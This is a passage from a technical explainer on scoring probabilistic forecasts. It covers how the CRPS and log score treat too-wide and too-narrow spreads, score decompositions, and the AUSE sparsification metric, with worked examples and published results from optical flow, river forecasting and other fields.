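Tuning a biased forecast on the CRPS alone makes its spread too wide for users who correct the bias themselves. If the true spread is 1 and the forecast's centre is wrong by 1, the spread with the lowest expected CRPS is about 1.47, slightly more than √2. Once the centre is corrected, that spread is 47% too wide. Leutbecher and Haiden, in *A new tool to understand changes in ensemble forecast skill*, warn of this problem at the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, where the CRPS of uncorrected forecasts is the main guide to developing medium-range forecasts. They recommend also calculating the CRPS after bias correction.

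The same paper uses a Gaussian approximation to trace changes in the CRPS to the bias, the variance of the errors and the ratio of spread to error. For temperature high above the tropics, one new version of the Centre's forecasting system had a CRPS several percent worse than the old version's. Under the approximation, bias accounted for 86% of the change, error variance for 14% and spread for less than 0.1%, although the bias had changed by less than 0.1 degrees. The CRPS alone could not have shown that the worse score was almost entirely due to accuracy.

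### Two wrong widths

*Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (Du, 2020) compares two Gaussian forecasts with the right centre, one too wide and the other too narrow by the same factor. For a factor of 2, these are the forecasts in the table with spreads of 2 and 0.5. The CRPS ranks the narrow forecast first, while the log score ranks the wide one first. Another strictly proper score, the spherical score, divides the density at the outcome by a measure of how concentrated the whole density is, and ranks the two forecasts equally.

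The identity explains why the CRPS favours the narrow forecast. Its second term, ∫ (F − G)² dx, stays the same if F and G trade places, so a forecast with spread 2 for a truth with spread 1 has the same excess as a forecast with spread 1 for a truth with spread 2. The second case is the same as a forecast with spread 0.5 for a truth with spread 1, except that all distances are doubled, which doubles the CRPS, including the excess. A forecast with twice the true spread therefore has exactly twice the excess of one with half the true spread, and in general a forecast k times too wide has k times the excess of one k times too narrow.

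This argument does not depend on the Gaussian shape. Buchweitz, Romano and Tibshirani (2025), in *Asymmetric Penalties Underlie Proper Loss Functions in Probabilistic Forecasting*, prove that the CRPS favours the narrow forecast in every scale family (a set of distributions that differ only by stretching). But Du was right to warn against generalising from the Gaussian case for other scores. The log score favours the wide forecast in most of the scale families that Buchweitz and colleagues examined, but it favours the narrow one in the inverse gamma family.

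The asymmetry also appears in real forecasts. Buchweitz and colleagues found that in Covid-19 forecasts and a retail forecasting competition, forecasters with relatively wide distributions generally ranked at least as high on the log score as on the CRPS. The reverse was generally true for forecasters with relatively narrow distributions.

This seems to conflict with Machete's proof that the CRPS treats errors of opposite sign alike. Machete adds an error to the true density to make one forecast and subtracts the same error to make another. The gaps between F and G are then equal in size but opposite in sign, and squaring removes the sign. For example, if the correct probability for the chair at the edge pixel is 0.6, a model that gives 0.7 and one that gives 0.5 both have an expected CRPS of 1.00 m, which is 0.04 m above the minimum. The log score is slightly better for the model that gives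 0.5, because that model is more uncertain.

Both results are correct, because halving and doubling a spread are not equal and opposite errors in Machete's sense. The Gaussian with the doubled spread differs from the true distribution over a wider range of values. Machete's summary that the CRPS penalizes too much and too little uncertainty equally is too broad, because it doesn't hold for errors in scale.

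Strict propriety guarantees only that the true distribution gets the best expected score. Strictly proper scores can disagree about any two imperfect forecasts, and all real models are imperfect, so choosing a score also means choosing which kind of error to tolerate. Du recommends always reporting the log score, partly because it depends only on the forecast density at the outcome. Machete argues that the choice should depend on how the forecast will be used. For instance, a score that favours concentrated forecasts may be better if overstating the chance of extreme inflation could set off panic buying.

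### Splitting the mean score into parts

The true distribution is unknown in practice, but a large test set can be used to estimate something similar to the floor and the excess. Meteorologists have done this for the Brier score since Murphy's work in 1973. They collect all the days on which a forecaster gave rain a 30% chance and count how often it rained. If it rained on half of those days, they replace the 30% with 50%, score the forecasts again, and take the improvement as a measure of miscalibration.

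Arnold, Walz and colleagues (2023), in *Decompositions of the mean continuous ranked probability score*, write the equivalent split for the CRPS as:

Mean CRPS = miscalibration − discrimination + uncertainty

Uncertainty is the mean CRPS from forecasting the distribution of all test-set outcomes for every case, so it doesn't depend on the model. Discrimination is this baseline score minus the score of the recalibrated forecasts. Miscalibration is the score of the original forecasts minus the score of the recalibrated ones.

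In the simulated weather from the discussion of calibration, outcomes had a variance of 1 around each day's centre and 2 overall. With unlimited data, the parts are:

| Forecaster | Miscalibration | Discrimination | Uncertainty | Mean CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the centre, states a spread of 1 | 0 | 0.234 | 0.798 | 0.564 |
| Knows the centre, states a spread of 2 | 0.092 | 0.234 | 0.798 | 0.656 |
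| Issues the climate average every day | 0 | 0 | 0.798 | 0.798 |

A forecaster who knows the centre but reports it as a single number scores 0.798, the same as the climate average. Splitting the score into miscalibration and discrimination shows how the two forecasts differ. The climate average is calibrated but uninformative, whereas the single number is informative (discrimination of 0.234) but badly calibrated (miscalibration of 0.234).

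Recalibration is the difficult step. In 2005, Candille and Talagrand proposed grouping cases with identical predictive distributions and replacing each prediction with the distribution of outcomes in its group. This is ideal in theory, but models rarely issue exactly the same distribution twice. Each group then contains a single case, and the recalibrated forecast is that case's outcome. Its CRPS is zero, so the method counts the whole mean CRPS as miscalibration.

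Hersbach's earlier method, from 2000, works on ensembles and is still popular. It sorts the members of each ensemble and, for each gap between neighbouring members, compares how often the outcome should fall below the gap with how often it does. With ten members, for instance, the outcome should fall below the gap between the third and fourth about 30% of the time. Hersbach squares the difference between the two frequencies, weights it by the average width of the gap, and adds up the results to get miscalibration. Discrimination is the remainder, and it can be negative, which makes no sense for a measure of information.

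Arnold and colleagues recalibrate with a method called isotonic distributional regression. It finds the distributions with the lowest mean CRPS on the test outcomes, under one constraint. If one original forecast gives every threshold at least as high a chance of being exceeded as another forecast does, the same must hold after recalibration. This guarantees that no part is negative. For one-day-ahead rainfall forecasts at Frankfurt Airport, with a mean CRPS of 0.75 mm and an uncertainty of 1.21 mm, the methods gave very different answers:

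| Recalibration method | Miscalibration (mm) | Discrimination (mm) |
|---|---|---|
| Hersbach, slightly modified | 0.08 | 0.54 |
| Separately at each threshold | 0.16 | 0.62 |
| Separately at each quantile level | 0.18 | 0.64 |
| Isotonic | 0.34 | 0.80 |
| Candille and Talagrand | 0.75 | 1.21 |

Miscalibration figures are comparable only if they come from the same method. Of the methods that work in practice, the isotonic method has the best theoretical support, but it fits the recalibrated forecasts to the same outcomes it scores them on, so in a small test set some of the measured miscalibration will be due to chance.

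It also has trouble with Gaussians of different widths. Their cumulative distribution functions always cross, so the constraint doesn't apply to them, and the method starts to fail in the same way as Candille and Talagrand's. Arnold and colleagues get around this by cutting off the far tails, where many of the crossings occur, which changes the mean CRPS by less than 0.1%. The computing time grows with the square of the number of cases, so they still recommend Hersbach's method for very large test sets.

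Leutbecher (2016) points out in *Ensemble Verification II* that the CRPS of two combined samples is the weighted average of their separate scores, but Hersbach's components must be recalculated from the combined data.

Discrimination here measures whether different predictions go with different outcomes. A model can achieve this through the centres of its predictions alone, so discrimination is different from ranking cases by their errors. When Arnold and colleagues compared methods on eight regression data sets, a Gaussian with the same spread for every case did surprisingly well on the mean CRPS, although its spread can't separate easy cases from hard ones. Monte Carlo dropout discriminated well but was poorly calibrated.

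### Why noisy cases dominate the mean

The CRPS is in the same units as the outcome, so the same relative error adds more to the score where the noise is larger. For a Gaussian outcome with standard deviation σ, the lowest expected CRPS is σ/√π, and halving the predicted standard deviation adds 0.046σ.

In the earlier test set of half easy pixels (noise of 0.1 m) and half hard ones (1 m), the hard pixels make up 91% of the mean CRPS even for a perfect model. Suppose two models predict every centre correctly but differ in spread. Model A predicts the right spread on hard pixels and three times the right spread on easy ones, while model B predicts the right spread on easy pixels and twice the right spread on hard ones. Model A has the better mean CRPS, 0.324 m against 0.356 m, despite its larger relative error. Model B has the better log score, because that score penalises a given relative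 error equally at any noise level.

Bolin and Wallin found a similar imbalance when they modelled the number of pedestrians on 227 street segments in Stockholm. Leaving out about 20 of the observations with the highest expected counts halved the mean CRPS, so a few busy streets could determine which of two models gets the better score.

The imbalance also makes the mean less reliable in small samples, because it depends on fewer cases. Bolin and Wallin simulated 500 series of 600 observations whose noise level kept changing, and compared the true model with models whose spread was slightly wrong. The true model scored best considerably less often under the CRPS than under the log score.

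Dividing each CRPS by the standard deviation of the training outcomes doesn't help here, because the noise varies within a data set. Meteorologists often divide the mean score by the mean score of a reference forecast, but this generally makes the score improper.

Bolin and Wallin instead propose the scaled CRPS, which uses the same two average distances as the ordinary one. With the sign changed so that lower is better, it is:

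SCRPS(F, y) = E|X − y| / E|X − X′| + ½ ln E|X − X′|

The first term measures the distance to the outcome relative to the prediction's own spread. With this term alone, a model could improve its score by predicting ever wider distributions. The logarithm penalizes width, and Bolin and Wallin prove that the combination is strictly proper.

If the noise and all the predictions become ten times larger, the ratio stays the same and the logarithm adds the same constant to every model's score, so the differences between models don't change. For a Gaussian, halving the correct spread worsens the score by 0.235 and doubling it worsens the score by 0.137, whatever the noise level. The scaled CRPS thus ranks model B ahead of model A, as the log score does. It also reverses the CRPS's order for the two wrong widths, so switching to it changes more than the balance between easy and hard cases.

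Bolin and Wallin call this property local scale invariance. Formally, a scoring rule has it if the penalty for a small error in centre or spread, proportional to the true spread, does not depend on that spread. *Locally tail-scale invariant scoring rules for evaluation of extreme value forecasts* (2023) extends the idea to extremes such as heavy rainfall, where a comparison may combine predictions from many locations.

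The scaled version lacks some of the CRPS's advantages. It has no unit, so a score of 0.2 can't be read as 0.2 m. It is also undefined when the prediction is a single number or all the members of an ensemble agree exactly, because E|X − X′| is then zero. A table that includes models without stated uncertainty therefore still needs the ordinary CRPS.

Sometimes the larger weight on noisy cases is appropriate. Bolin and Wallin consider predicting disease cases in counties of different sizes, where weighting every county equally would give a person in a small county more influence than a person in a large one. Similarly, if a robot's risk of collision depends on the error in metres, an error of 1 m should count for more than an error of 10 cm, regardless of how noisy the pixel is.

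## How is the area under the sparsification error curve (AUSE) calculated?

The AUSE tests whether a model's uncertainty identifies the predictions to distrust, because a good CRPS doesn't guarantee that it does. To calculate the AUSE, one removes the most uncertain predictions step by step, tracks the average error of those that remain, and compares this error with the error under the best possible order of removal for that model.

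### Confidence measures for optical flow

The method comes from research on optical flow, the estimation of how far and in which direction each pixel moves between two video frames. The usual error measure is the endpoint error, the distance in pixels between the estimated and true displacement. Some estimates are nearly always wrong, for example where a moving object hides part of the background, so researchers looked for confidence measures to identify them.

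*Uncertainty Estimates and Multi-Hypotheses Networks for Optical Flow* (Ilg, Çiçek and colleagues, 2018) describes several of these measures. In 2007, Kondermann and colleagues checked whether the motion around a pixel resembled typical motion patterns, and in 2008 they turned the idea into a statistical hypothesis test. Mac Aodha and colleagues (2013) trained a classifier to predict whether a pixel's endpoint error would exceed a threshold, and used the classifier's probability as the uncertainty. Wannenwetsch and colleagues (2017) built ProbFlow, which calculates a mean and covariance for the flow from the energy function that a classical flow method minimises.

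Hypothesis test results, classifier probabilities and variances have no common scale, but each can rank pixels by uncertainty. All three groups therefore used sparsification plots. They removed the most uncertain pixels, a few percent at a time, and plotted the mean error of the rest. This sparsification curve falls if the uncertainty is informative. In a plot for one network that Ilg and colleagues trained, removing the most uncertain 20% of pixels halved the mean endpoint error.

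Whether that is a good result depends on how far the error could have fallen. Removing the pixels with the largest actual errors first is the best possible order, and it gives the oracle curve. This order requires the true flow, so the oracle curve is available only for evaluation. Each model has its own oracle curve because the curve depends on the model's errors, and Ilg and colleagues concluded that plotting different models' sparsification curves together is not a fair comparison. They subtracted each model's oracle curve from its sparsification curve, called the difference the sparsification error, and summarized it by the area under its curve, the AUSE.

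### A worked example with five cases

Suppose a model makes five predictions with absolute errors of 3, 4, 1, 2 and 0, listed from the most to the least uncertain. The oracle removes them in the order 4, 3, 2, 1, 0.

| Fraction removed | Errors left, by uncertainty | Mean | Errors left, oracle | Mean | Sparsification error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3, 4, 1, 2, 0 | 2 | 4, 3, 2, 1, 0 | 2 | 0 |
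| 20% | 4, 1, 2, 0 | 1.75 | 3, 2, 1, 0 | 1.5 | 0.25 |
| 40% | 1, 2, 0 | 1 | 2, 1, 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 60% | 2, 0 | 1 | 1, 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 80% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each step removes a fifth of the cases, so each gap is 0.2 wide. The area is (0.25 + 0.5) × 0.2 = 0.15, in the same unit as the errors. Dividing by the mean error of all five cases, which is 2, gives 0.075.

The model ranked two pairs of cases in the wrong order. It assigned more uncertainty to the case with an error of 3 than to the one with an error of 4, and more to the case with an error of 1 than to the one with an error of 2. The errors differ by 1 in both pairs, but the first mistake adds 0.05 to the area and the second adds 0.10, because the second difference is averaged over fewer remaining cases.

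A second model shows why subtracting the oracle curve is necessary but not sufficient. Its errors, again from the most to the least uncertain case, are 0, 0.05, 0.1, 0.15 and 0.2, so its uncertainty ranking is exactly backwards. Its sparsification curve rises from 0.1 to 0.2, yet stays below the first model's curve until only one case is left, because the second model is more accurate. Subtracting its oracle curve leaves an area of 0.10, which is still better than the first model's 0.15. Dividing each area by the model's mean error gives 1.0 for the second model and 0.075 for the first, which correctly shows that the second model's ranking is worse.

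### The formal definition

Ilg and colleagues described the AUSE in words. Kristoffersson Lind and colleagues supplied a formula in 2024 because they knew of no earlier one. In slightly simpler notation, it is:

AUSE = (1/M) ∫₀¹ (U(α) − O(α)) dα

Here M is the mean absolute error of all cases. U(α) is the mean absolute error of the cases that remain after removing the fraction α with the highest uncertainty, and O(α) is the mean absolute error of those that remain after removing the fraction α with the largest absolute errors. In practice, a sum over the test cases replaces the integral, as in the example.

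The AUSE can't be negative, because the oracle keeps the subset with the lowest mean error at each size. Kristoffersson Lind and colleagues note that it has no clear upper limit. If 99 of 100 predictions are perfect and the other one has the lowest predicted uncertainty, the AUSE is about 5.2, and adding more perfect predictions to the test set slowly increases it.

Rearranging the sum shows how much each error matters. Number the N cases from 1 for the most certain to N for the most uncertain. Case i remains as long as at least i cases are left, and when k cases are left it contributes 1/k of its error to the mean. The area under the sparsification curve is therefore a weighted average of the errors eᵢ:

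Area under U = (1/N) Σᵢ wᵢeᵢ, where wᵢ = 1/i + 1/(i + 1) + ... + 1/N

The weights average 1 but vary widely. In a large test set, a case has a weight of about 2.3 if 10% of the cases are more certain than it is, 0.7 if half are, and 0.1 if 90% are. The most certain case among 1,000 has a weight of 7.5. The oracle's area applies the same weights to the errors sorted from smallest to largest, so the AUSE depends most on large errors in predictions with low estimated uncertainty. This suits a user who plans to keep only the most certain predictions, but a few faulty measurements among those cases can noticeably raise the score.

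The mean error is undefined once all cases have been removed, so a program has to stop earlier or assume a value for the last point. The definition also allows cases with equal uncertainty to be removed in any order. If the first two of the five cases were tied, the area would be 0.15 or 0.10, depending on which one the program removed first. Many sorting functions keep tied cases in their original order, so the result can depend on the order of the cases in the file. Replacing the errors of tied cases with their average before calculating U(α) solves this, because it gives the expected result of removing them in random order.

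### The experiment that introduced the AUSE

Ilg and colleagues developed the measure to find out which kind of neural network gives the best uncertainty estimates for optical flow. They trained variants of one network, FlowNetC, on synthetic images and tested them on Sintel, a set of animated film scenes in which the true motion is known. The figures here come from the "clean" version of the scenes, which leaves out effects such as motion blur.

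Their ensembles each had eight members. For dropout, they ran one network eight times. For the bootstrapped ensemble, they trained eight networks separately, each on a different 67% of the training data. For the snapshot ensemble, they trained one network while repeatedly raising and lowering its learning rate, and saved a copy at the end of each cycle.

Each ensemble was tested in two forms. In the simpler form, each member predicts only the motion, and the uncertainty is the variance among the eight predictions. In the other, each member also predicts a variance, and the uncertainty also includes the average of these variances.

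| Method | AUSE, members predict motion only | AUSE, members also predict variance | Time per image pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | not applicable | 0.133 | 38 ms |
| Dropout | 0.212 | 0.158 | 320 ms |
| Snapshot ensemble | 0.191 | 0.134 | 304 ms |
| Bootstrapped ensemble | 0.209 | 0.127 | 304 ms |
| Bootstrapped ensemble with merging network | not tested | 0.102 | 332 ms |
| Multi-hypothesis network with merging network | not tested | 0.095 | 60 ms |

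A single network that predicted its own variance ranked its errors better than any ensemble that relied only on disagreement among its members. Ilg and colleagues attribute this to the training loss, which lets the network predict a large variance for an outlier instead of distorting its motion estimate to fit it. In the process, the network learns where outliers occur. They suggest that members of an ensemble learn to do this in similar ways, which would explain why adding seven more networks only lowered the AUSE from 0.133 to 0.127.

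More disagreement between ensemble members didn't mean a better ranking, because AUSE depends on where the members disagree rather than how much. Among the ensembles without predicted variances, the average variance between members was 9.52 for the bootstrapped ensemble and 3.50 for the snapshot ensemble, but the snapshot ensemble had the lower AUSE.

The multi-hypothesis network outputs eight candidate motions for each pixel. Training penalizes only the candidate closest to the truth, so the network does best to spread its candidates over several plausible answers where the motion is ambiguous. A second network then merges them into one prediction with one variance. This final output used much less information than the candidates contained. Its mean endpoint error was 3.36 pixels, compared with the 1.89 pixels that would have resulted from using the true flow to choose the best candidate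 at every pixel.

The multi-hypothesis network had the lowest AUSE, 0.095, but its multiple hypotheses may not be the main reason. Adding a merging network to the ordinary bootstrapped ensemble lowered its AUSE from 0.127 to 0.102, nearly as low. The multi-hypothesis network has a clearer advantage in speed, since it takes less than a fifth of the ensemble's time.

### Accuracy and ranking can disagree

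Ilg and colleagues also compared their network with ProbFlow, then the leading method for uncertainty in optical flow. They used a different training schedule for this comparison, so the multi-hypothesis network's AUSE on Sintel clean is 0.117 instead of 0.095. The other data set, KITTI, contains real driving scenes.

| Data set | Method | Endpoint error (pixels) | AUSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sintel clean | ProbFlow | 1.87 | 0.162 |
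| Sintel clean | Multi-hypothesis network | 2.58 | 0.117 |
| KITTI | ProbFlow | 8.95 | 0.466 |
| KITTI | Multi-hypothesis network | 7.84 | 0.151 |

On Sintel clean, ProbFlow estimated motion more accurately than the network but had the worse AUSE. On KITTI, the network was both more accurate and better at ranking its errors. This is evidence against the idea that the network ranks its errors well only because an inaccurate model makes obvious mistakes that are easy to flag.

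But the result on Sintel clean depends on the normalisation. Multiplying each AUSE by the mean endpoint error gives about 0.30 pixels for both methods, so they would be roughly tied without normalisation. This is approximate because Ilg and colleagues normalised each image separately. On KITTI, the same calculation gives about 4.2 pixels for ProbFlow and 1.2 for the network, so the network has the lower AUSE with or without normalisation.

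The AUSE is still used for optical flow. *U2Flow* (Sun, Lin and colleagues, 2026) trained a network without any true flow data and reported an AUSE of 0.11 on Sintel and 0.12 on KITTI. A traditional check, which compares the forward and backward flow between two frames, scored 0.19 and 0.21. Increasing the network's refinement rounds from 2 to 16 cut the endpoint error on the harder "final" version of Sintel from 3.52 to 2.30 pixels, while the AUSE stayed between 0.10 and 0.11. The later rounds made the flow more accurate without improving how well the estimated uncertainty ranked the errors.

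Calculating the AUSE takes an extra step for some methods. *Probabilistic Pyramidal Optical Flow via Iterated Extended Kalman Filtering over Image Resolutions* (Wang and Micheli, 2026) outputs a covariance matrix for each pixel's motion, which has to be reduced to one number before the pixels can be sorted. The way it is reduced can reverse the order of two pixels. For example, a pixel with variances of 4 and 0.01 in two independent directions ranks as more uncertain than a pixel with variances of 1 and 1 if the variances are added, but less uncertain if they are multiplied.

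### Why published values differ

Yu, Franchi and Aldea (2021), in *SLURP*, rebuilt the multi-hypothesis method on a different flow network and reported an AUSE of 2.61 on Sintel clean, 27 times the 0.095 originally reported. The different network and training can hardly explain the whole difference. They removed pixels in steps of 5% and may have added up the 20 gaps without multiplying by the step width. This is a guess, but it would make the comparable value 2.61 × 0.05 = 0.13, close to the original result.

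Even when papers agree on how to add up the gaps, several other choices affect the value. For the five cases in the worked example, the common options give:

| Version | Value |
|---|---|
| Mean absolute error, not normalised | 0.15 |
| Mean absolute error, divided by the mean error of all cases | 0.075 |
| Root-mean-square error, not normalised | 0.226 |
| Root-mean-square error, divided by its value for all cases | 0.092 |
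| Mean absolute error, divided by the area for a random order | 0.15 |
| Area gained over a random order (higher is better) | 0.85 |

The root-mean-square error gives large errors more weight. With it, the sparsification curve for the five cases rises from 1.29 to 1.41 at the step that removes the error of 1 but keeps the error of 2.

Using relative errors can also change the oracle's order. An error of 0.5 m at a distance of 2 m is 25%, while an error of 1 m at 10 m is only 10%, so an oracle for relative errors removes the 0.5 m error first and an oracle for absolute errors removes the 1 m error first. Yu and colleagues calculated both versions for depth models and labelled them AUSE-RMSE and AUSE-Absrel. They trained a second network to predict the main network's errors and compared this method with five others. On street scenes from a data set that the models had not trained on, their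 method ranked second of six on AUSE-RMSE but fifth on AUSE-Absrel. An AUSE is therefore hard to interpret unless its error measure is named, and reporting only one version may give a one-sided picture.

Another choice is whether to sort the pixels within each image or across the whole data set. In their main results, Ilg and colleagues normalised and sorted each image separately, then averaged the curves. Yu and colleagues also sorted image by image, because sorting every pixel in the data set at once would have taken too much memory.

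Sorting pixels within each image and sorting them across the whole data set can give opposite results. Suppose one image has errors of 1 and 2 cm with predicted uncertainties of 3 and 4 cm, and another has errors of 10 and 20 cm with predicted uncertainties of 1 and 2 cm. Within each image, the uncertainties rank the errors perfectly, so the average AUSE is 0. Across both images, the largest errors have the lowest uncertainties, and the AUSE is 0.86, compared with an average of 0.54 for a random order. Both approaches test whether the uncertainty locates errors within an image, but sorting across the data set also tests whether it identifies the images on which the model does badly, which matters when a robot has to decide whether to trust a whole image.

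Ilg and colleagues note that calculating AUSE image by image gives easy and hard images equal weight, and can treat a tiny error in one image like a huge error in another. When they repeated their comparison across the whole data set, the multi-hypothesis network still had the best AUSE. But it and the merged ensemble now did slightly worse than the other ensembles on the pixels with the highest uncertainty.

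### Comparison with a random order

Dividing by the mean error makes the AUSE independent of the unit, but what counts as a poor result still depends on how the errors are distributed. Removing points in random order leaves the mean error unchanged on average, so the sparsification curve is flat. The normalized AUSE of a random order is 0.50 if the absolute errors are spread evenly between zero and a maximum, about 0.57 if the errors are Gaussian, and about 0.64 if their sizes follow an exponential distribution. An AUSE of 0.55 could therefore be slightly better or slightly worse than chance.

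Dividing the AUSE by the area for a random order gives a ratio that is 0 for a perfect order, 1 for a random one, and more than 1 for an order worse than random. In the worked example, the random order has gaps of 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2, which give an area of 1.0, so the model's ratio is 0.15. The more accurate model with the backwards order has a ratio of 2. If all errors are equal, the ratio is undefined, because every order then has an area of 0.

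Some researchers instead report the area under the random gain (AURG), which is the area between the flat random curve and the model's sparsification curve. A higher AURG is better, and a negative one means the order is worse than random. The AURG and the AUSE add up to the AUSE of a random order, so in the example the AURG is 1.0 − 0.15 = 0.85. Without normalisation, the AURG tends to be higher for less accurate models because they have more error to remove. If the more accurate model in the example had a perfect order instead of a backwards one, its AURG would be only 0.05.

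Samra, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Image Fidelity Is Not Field Fidelity*, chose to divide by the value for a random order so that they could compare conditions with very different errors. They reconstructed the density and temperature of the gas around the Sun from simulated images, trained ten networks from different random seeds, and used the disagreement between the networks as the uncertainty. They stopped the calculation after removing 95% of the points, because the mean of the few remaining points is noisy.

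For density under strong noise, the disagreement scored 0.27. A simpler indicator, which treats regions that emit little light as uncertain, scored 0.52, even though it used the true density and temperature, which would be unknown in practice. In some tests with few viewing angles, that indicator scored above 1, so discarding the regions it flagged was worse than discarding regions at random.

Samra and colleagues then introduced an error that all ten networks shared, by generating the images with 40% more light from silicon than in the networks' physical model. The networks' predictions were still largely similar but often wrong, and the score for density rose to 0.93, close to the score for a random order.

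## Does a low AUSE mean the uncertainty is the right size?

A low AUSE doesn't mean that the uncertainty is the right size. The calculation uses the stated uncertainties only to rank the predictions, so multiplying them all by ten, squaring them, or making any other change that preserves their order doesn't change the result. The CRPS does respond to such changes. If a Gaussian prediction has the right centre and the right spread σ, multiplying the spread by ten raises the expected CRPS from 0.56σ to 2.38σ.

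Conversely, a model whose uncertainty is exactly right usually has an AUSE well above zero, because some errors are small by chance even where the uncertainty is large.

### Same order, different scale

*CUAHN-VIO* (Xu and de Croon, 2022) gives a simple example in which three predictions have errors of 1, 2 and 3. One method assigns them variances of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, and another assigns 10, 20 and 30. The first method greatly understates the errors and the second overstates them, but both rank the predictions perfectly, so both have an AUSE of zero.

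Xu and de Croon were building a navigation system for small drones, in which a network estimates how the view from a downward-facing camera shifts between two frames. Because of this blind spot, they also counted how many errors fell within three stated standard deviations. For a calibrated Gaussian, 99.7% should. They trained the network to imitate three different targets:

| Training target | AUSE | Errors within three standard deviations |
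|---|---|---|
| The true shift | 370.0 | 97.6% |
| The output of a larger network | 357.3 | 87.0% |
| The output of a network of similar size | 565.9 | 79.1% |

The AUSE values are large because Xu and de Croon summed the points of the curve without multiplying by the step width. The second network has the best AUSE, yet 13% of its errors fall outside an interval that should exclude only 0.3% of them. When Xu and de Croon started this network's training from pretrained weights, its AUSE rose by only about a tenth, to between 388 and 400, but the interval's coverage fell to around 60%.

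*ViscNet* (Sohn, Moon and colleagues, 2025) trained a network to estimate the viscosity of a liquid from videos of it being stirred. Its AUSE was 0.303, compared with 0.785 for a random order, but its stated standard deviations were about twice as large as they should have been. Multiplying all of them by 0.504 reduced the calibration error, a sum of squared gaps between stated and actual coverage, from 0.1154 to 0.0104. The AUSE did not reveal the original problem, and this rescaling could not change it, because AUSE uses the standard deviations only to rank the predictions.

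### River forecasts with a good ranking and a spread far too small

If the uncertainties are all wrong by the same factor, one multiplication fixes them. Gallant and Wilson (2026), in *Ranked Right, Sized Wrong*, found a worse case in forecasts of river flow. They trained ten networks on daily weather and flow records from 1980 to 2005 for 269 catchments in western Canada. The networks differed only in their random starting weights and the order of the training data. Gallant and Wilson used the average of the ten networks' outputs as the prediction and the variance as the uncertainty, and tested both on about 878,000 daily flows from 2013 to 2022.

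To check the scale, they divided the standard deviation of the errors by the spread of the ensemble. They first multiplied the spread by √(11/10), because the average of ten networks is itself slightly uncertain. If the true flow behaved like the output of an eleventh network, the ratio would be 1. They found much higher ratios:

| Days in the test period | Errors relative to the corrected spread |
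|---|---|
| Lowest 90% of observed flows | about 2 |
| Highest 10% of observed flows | 5.8 |
| Above the 99th percentile of 1980–2005 | 10.4 |
| Above the 99.9th percentile of 1980–2005 | 14.4 |
| Above the highest flow of 1980–2005 | 17.9 |

The AUSE over the whole test set was 0.071, calculated from root-mean-square errors divided by the root-mean-square error for all cases. A random order would give an AUSE of a little over 0.8, based on the curve points that Gallant and Wilson list. Anyone who looked only at the AUSE would conclude that the uncertainty was excellent.

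The networks' disagreement can rank errors well and still be too small, because it reflects only part of the error. If all ten networks make the same mistake, for example because the rainfall data are faulty, that mistake doesn't show up in their disagreement. The same is true of the shared error in the solar reconstructions of Samra and colleagues. The ranking stays good as long as shared mistakes tend to be large on the days when the disagreement is large.

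The largest ratios need some caution because grouping days by observed flow selects days with large errors. A day enters the group of record flows partly because the river rose unexpectedly high. When Gallant and Wilson grouped days by predicted flow, the ratio in the top tenth fell from 5.8 to 4.3. The ratio also includes natural randomness and measurement error, which this kind of ensemble isn't designed to represent. But hydrologists usually put the measurement error of high flows at 10 to 20%, which can't explain a ratio that grows this much.

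No single factor would correct these forecasts, because the errors grew faster than the spread. Across groups of days, the size of the errors grew roughly as the spread to the power 1.30, so errors are about twenty times larger where the spread is ten times larger. A factor that is right for calm days is then about half what is needed on days with ten times the spread. Gallant and Wilson recommend a correction that depends on the flow.

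They also tried sorting the days by predicted flow alone, from the highest to the lowest, with no uncertainty estimate at all. This did almost as well:

| Order of removal | Error left after removing 10% of all days | Error left after removing 10% of the highest-flow days |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble spread | 29% | 61% |
| Predicted flow | 35% | 67% |
| Oracle | 14% | 21% |
| Random | 100% | 100% |

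The AUSE is thus low mostly because high flows are harder to predict in absolute terms. Ranking by the size of the prediction requires only the predictions themselves, and it is a harder baseline to beat than a random order wherever errors grow with the quantity being predicted. Depth estimation is probably one such case, since errors in metres tend to be larger for distant surfaces.

Pooling the catchments also lowered the AUSE. When it was calculated separately for each catchment, the median was roughly 0.136, and about nine out of ten catchments were above the pooled value of 0.071. The pooled value is therefore probably low partly because the predicted uncertainty separates hard rivers from easy ones. The catchments with the lowest AUSE also didn't have the best-scaled uncertainty. The median ratio of errors to spread was 3.45 in the tenth of catchments with the lowest AUSE, compared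 with 2.48 in the tenth with the highest. The rank correlation between AUSE and this ratio was weak, at −0.23.

The ranking of uncertainties can even improve while their scale gets worse. Tolloso, Bacciu and Bonati (2026), in *Multi-Fidelity Training Reshapes Uncertainty Decomposition in Atomistic Models*, trained ensembles of ten networks to predict the energies of molecules in different arrangements of their atoms. Each network predicted a mean and a variance. The training data came from the lower-energy half of each molecule's arrangements, and one test used only higher-energy ones. The ranking was better on this test than on a low-energy test, but the calibration error grew about fourfold for networks trained only on accurate reference energies, which take a lot of computation. It grew about sevenfold for networks first trained on a larger set of energies that take less computation.

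Tolloso and colleagues explain the better ranking by saying that the high-energy errors are easier to rank because of their size. They attribute most of the worse calibration to the predicted variances. A network learns these from its training errors, which keep shrinking as training continues, while its errors on new molecules stay about the same. Recalibrating the ensembles on low-energy data didn't fix the problem at high energies.

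### The best achievable AUSE

A perfect model's AUSE depends on how its errors are distributed. If the noise is constant and the model predicts the right centre and spread for every case, all its stated uncertainties are equal. The order of removal is then effectively random, so the area under the normalised sparsification curve averages 1, and the average AUSE is 1 minus the average area under the oracle curve.

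To find that area, let Q(p) be the quantile function of the absolute errors, meaning that a fraction p of the errors are no larger than Q(p). When the oracle has left a fraction t of the cases, these are the ones with the smallest errors, and their mean error is:

(1/t) ∫₀ᵗ Q(p) dp

The area under the oracle curve is the integral of this expression over t from 0 to 1. Changing the order of integration makes it simpler. The error at level p is among the remaining ones for every t from p to 1, so its total weight is the integral of 1/t over that range, which is −ln p. Dividing by the mean error gives:

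Normalised oracle area = ∫₀¹ Q(p)(−ln p) dp / ∫₀¹ Q(p) dp

The weight −ln p is the large-sample version of the weights in the sum for the area under the sparsification curve. *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* (2024) derives the same logarithmic weight for classifiers that may decline to answer.

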